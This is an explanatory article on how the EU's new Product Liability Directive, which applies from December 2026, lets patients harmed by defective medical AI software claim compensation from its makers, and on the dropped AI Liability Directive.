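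### The EU's new product liability rules

From 9 December 2026, patients in the EU have a clearer route to compensation from software makers under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the Product Liability Directive. It replaces rules from 1985 that left it unclear whether standalone software counted as a product. Under its recitals, as reproduced by Lexaris, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

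Under the directive, the patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A court can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence it has to disclose, or if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act's oversight duties will not count among those requirements for medical devices before August 2028, so until then a patient would have to rely mainly on the device regulations.

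Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the maker owes the patient. If defective software missed a tumour and the radiologist who checked its output missed it too, the maker still owes the patient the same amount, though national law may let it recover part of the money from the radiologist or her hospital.

The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* moved this date one day earlier. Patients harmed by older software may still have to argue that it is a product.

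A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people suing over fault in using or supplying AI. In some cases, courts could have presumed that the fault led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission introduced the directive in 2022 but later dropped it from its plans for 2025, Eskenazi and colleagues report. Claims against clinicians and hospitals therefore still depend on each country's law. The new product rules don't help a patient whose radiologist dismissed a correct alert, because the software worked.
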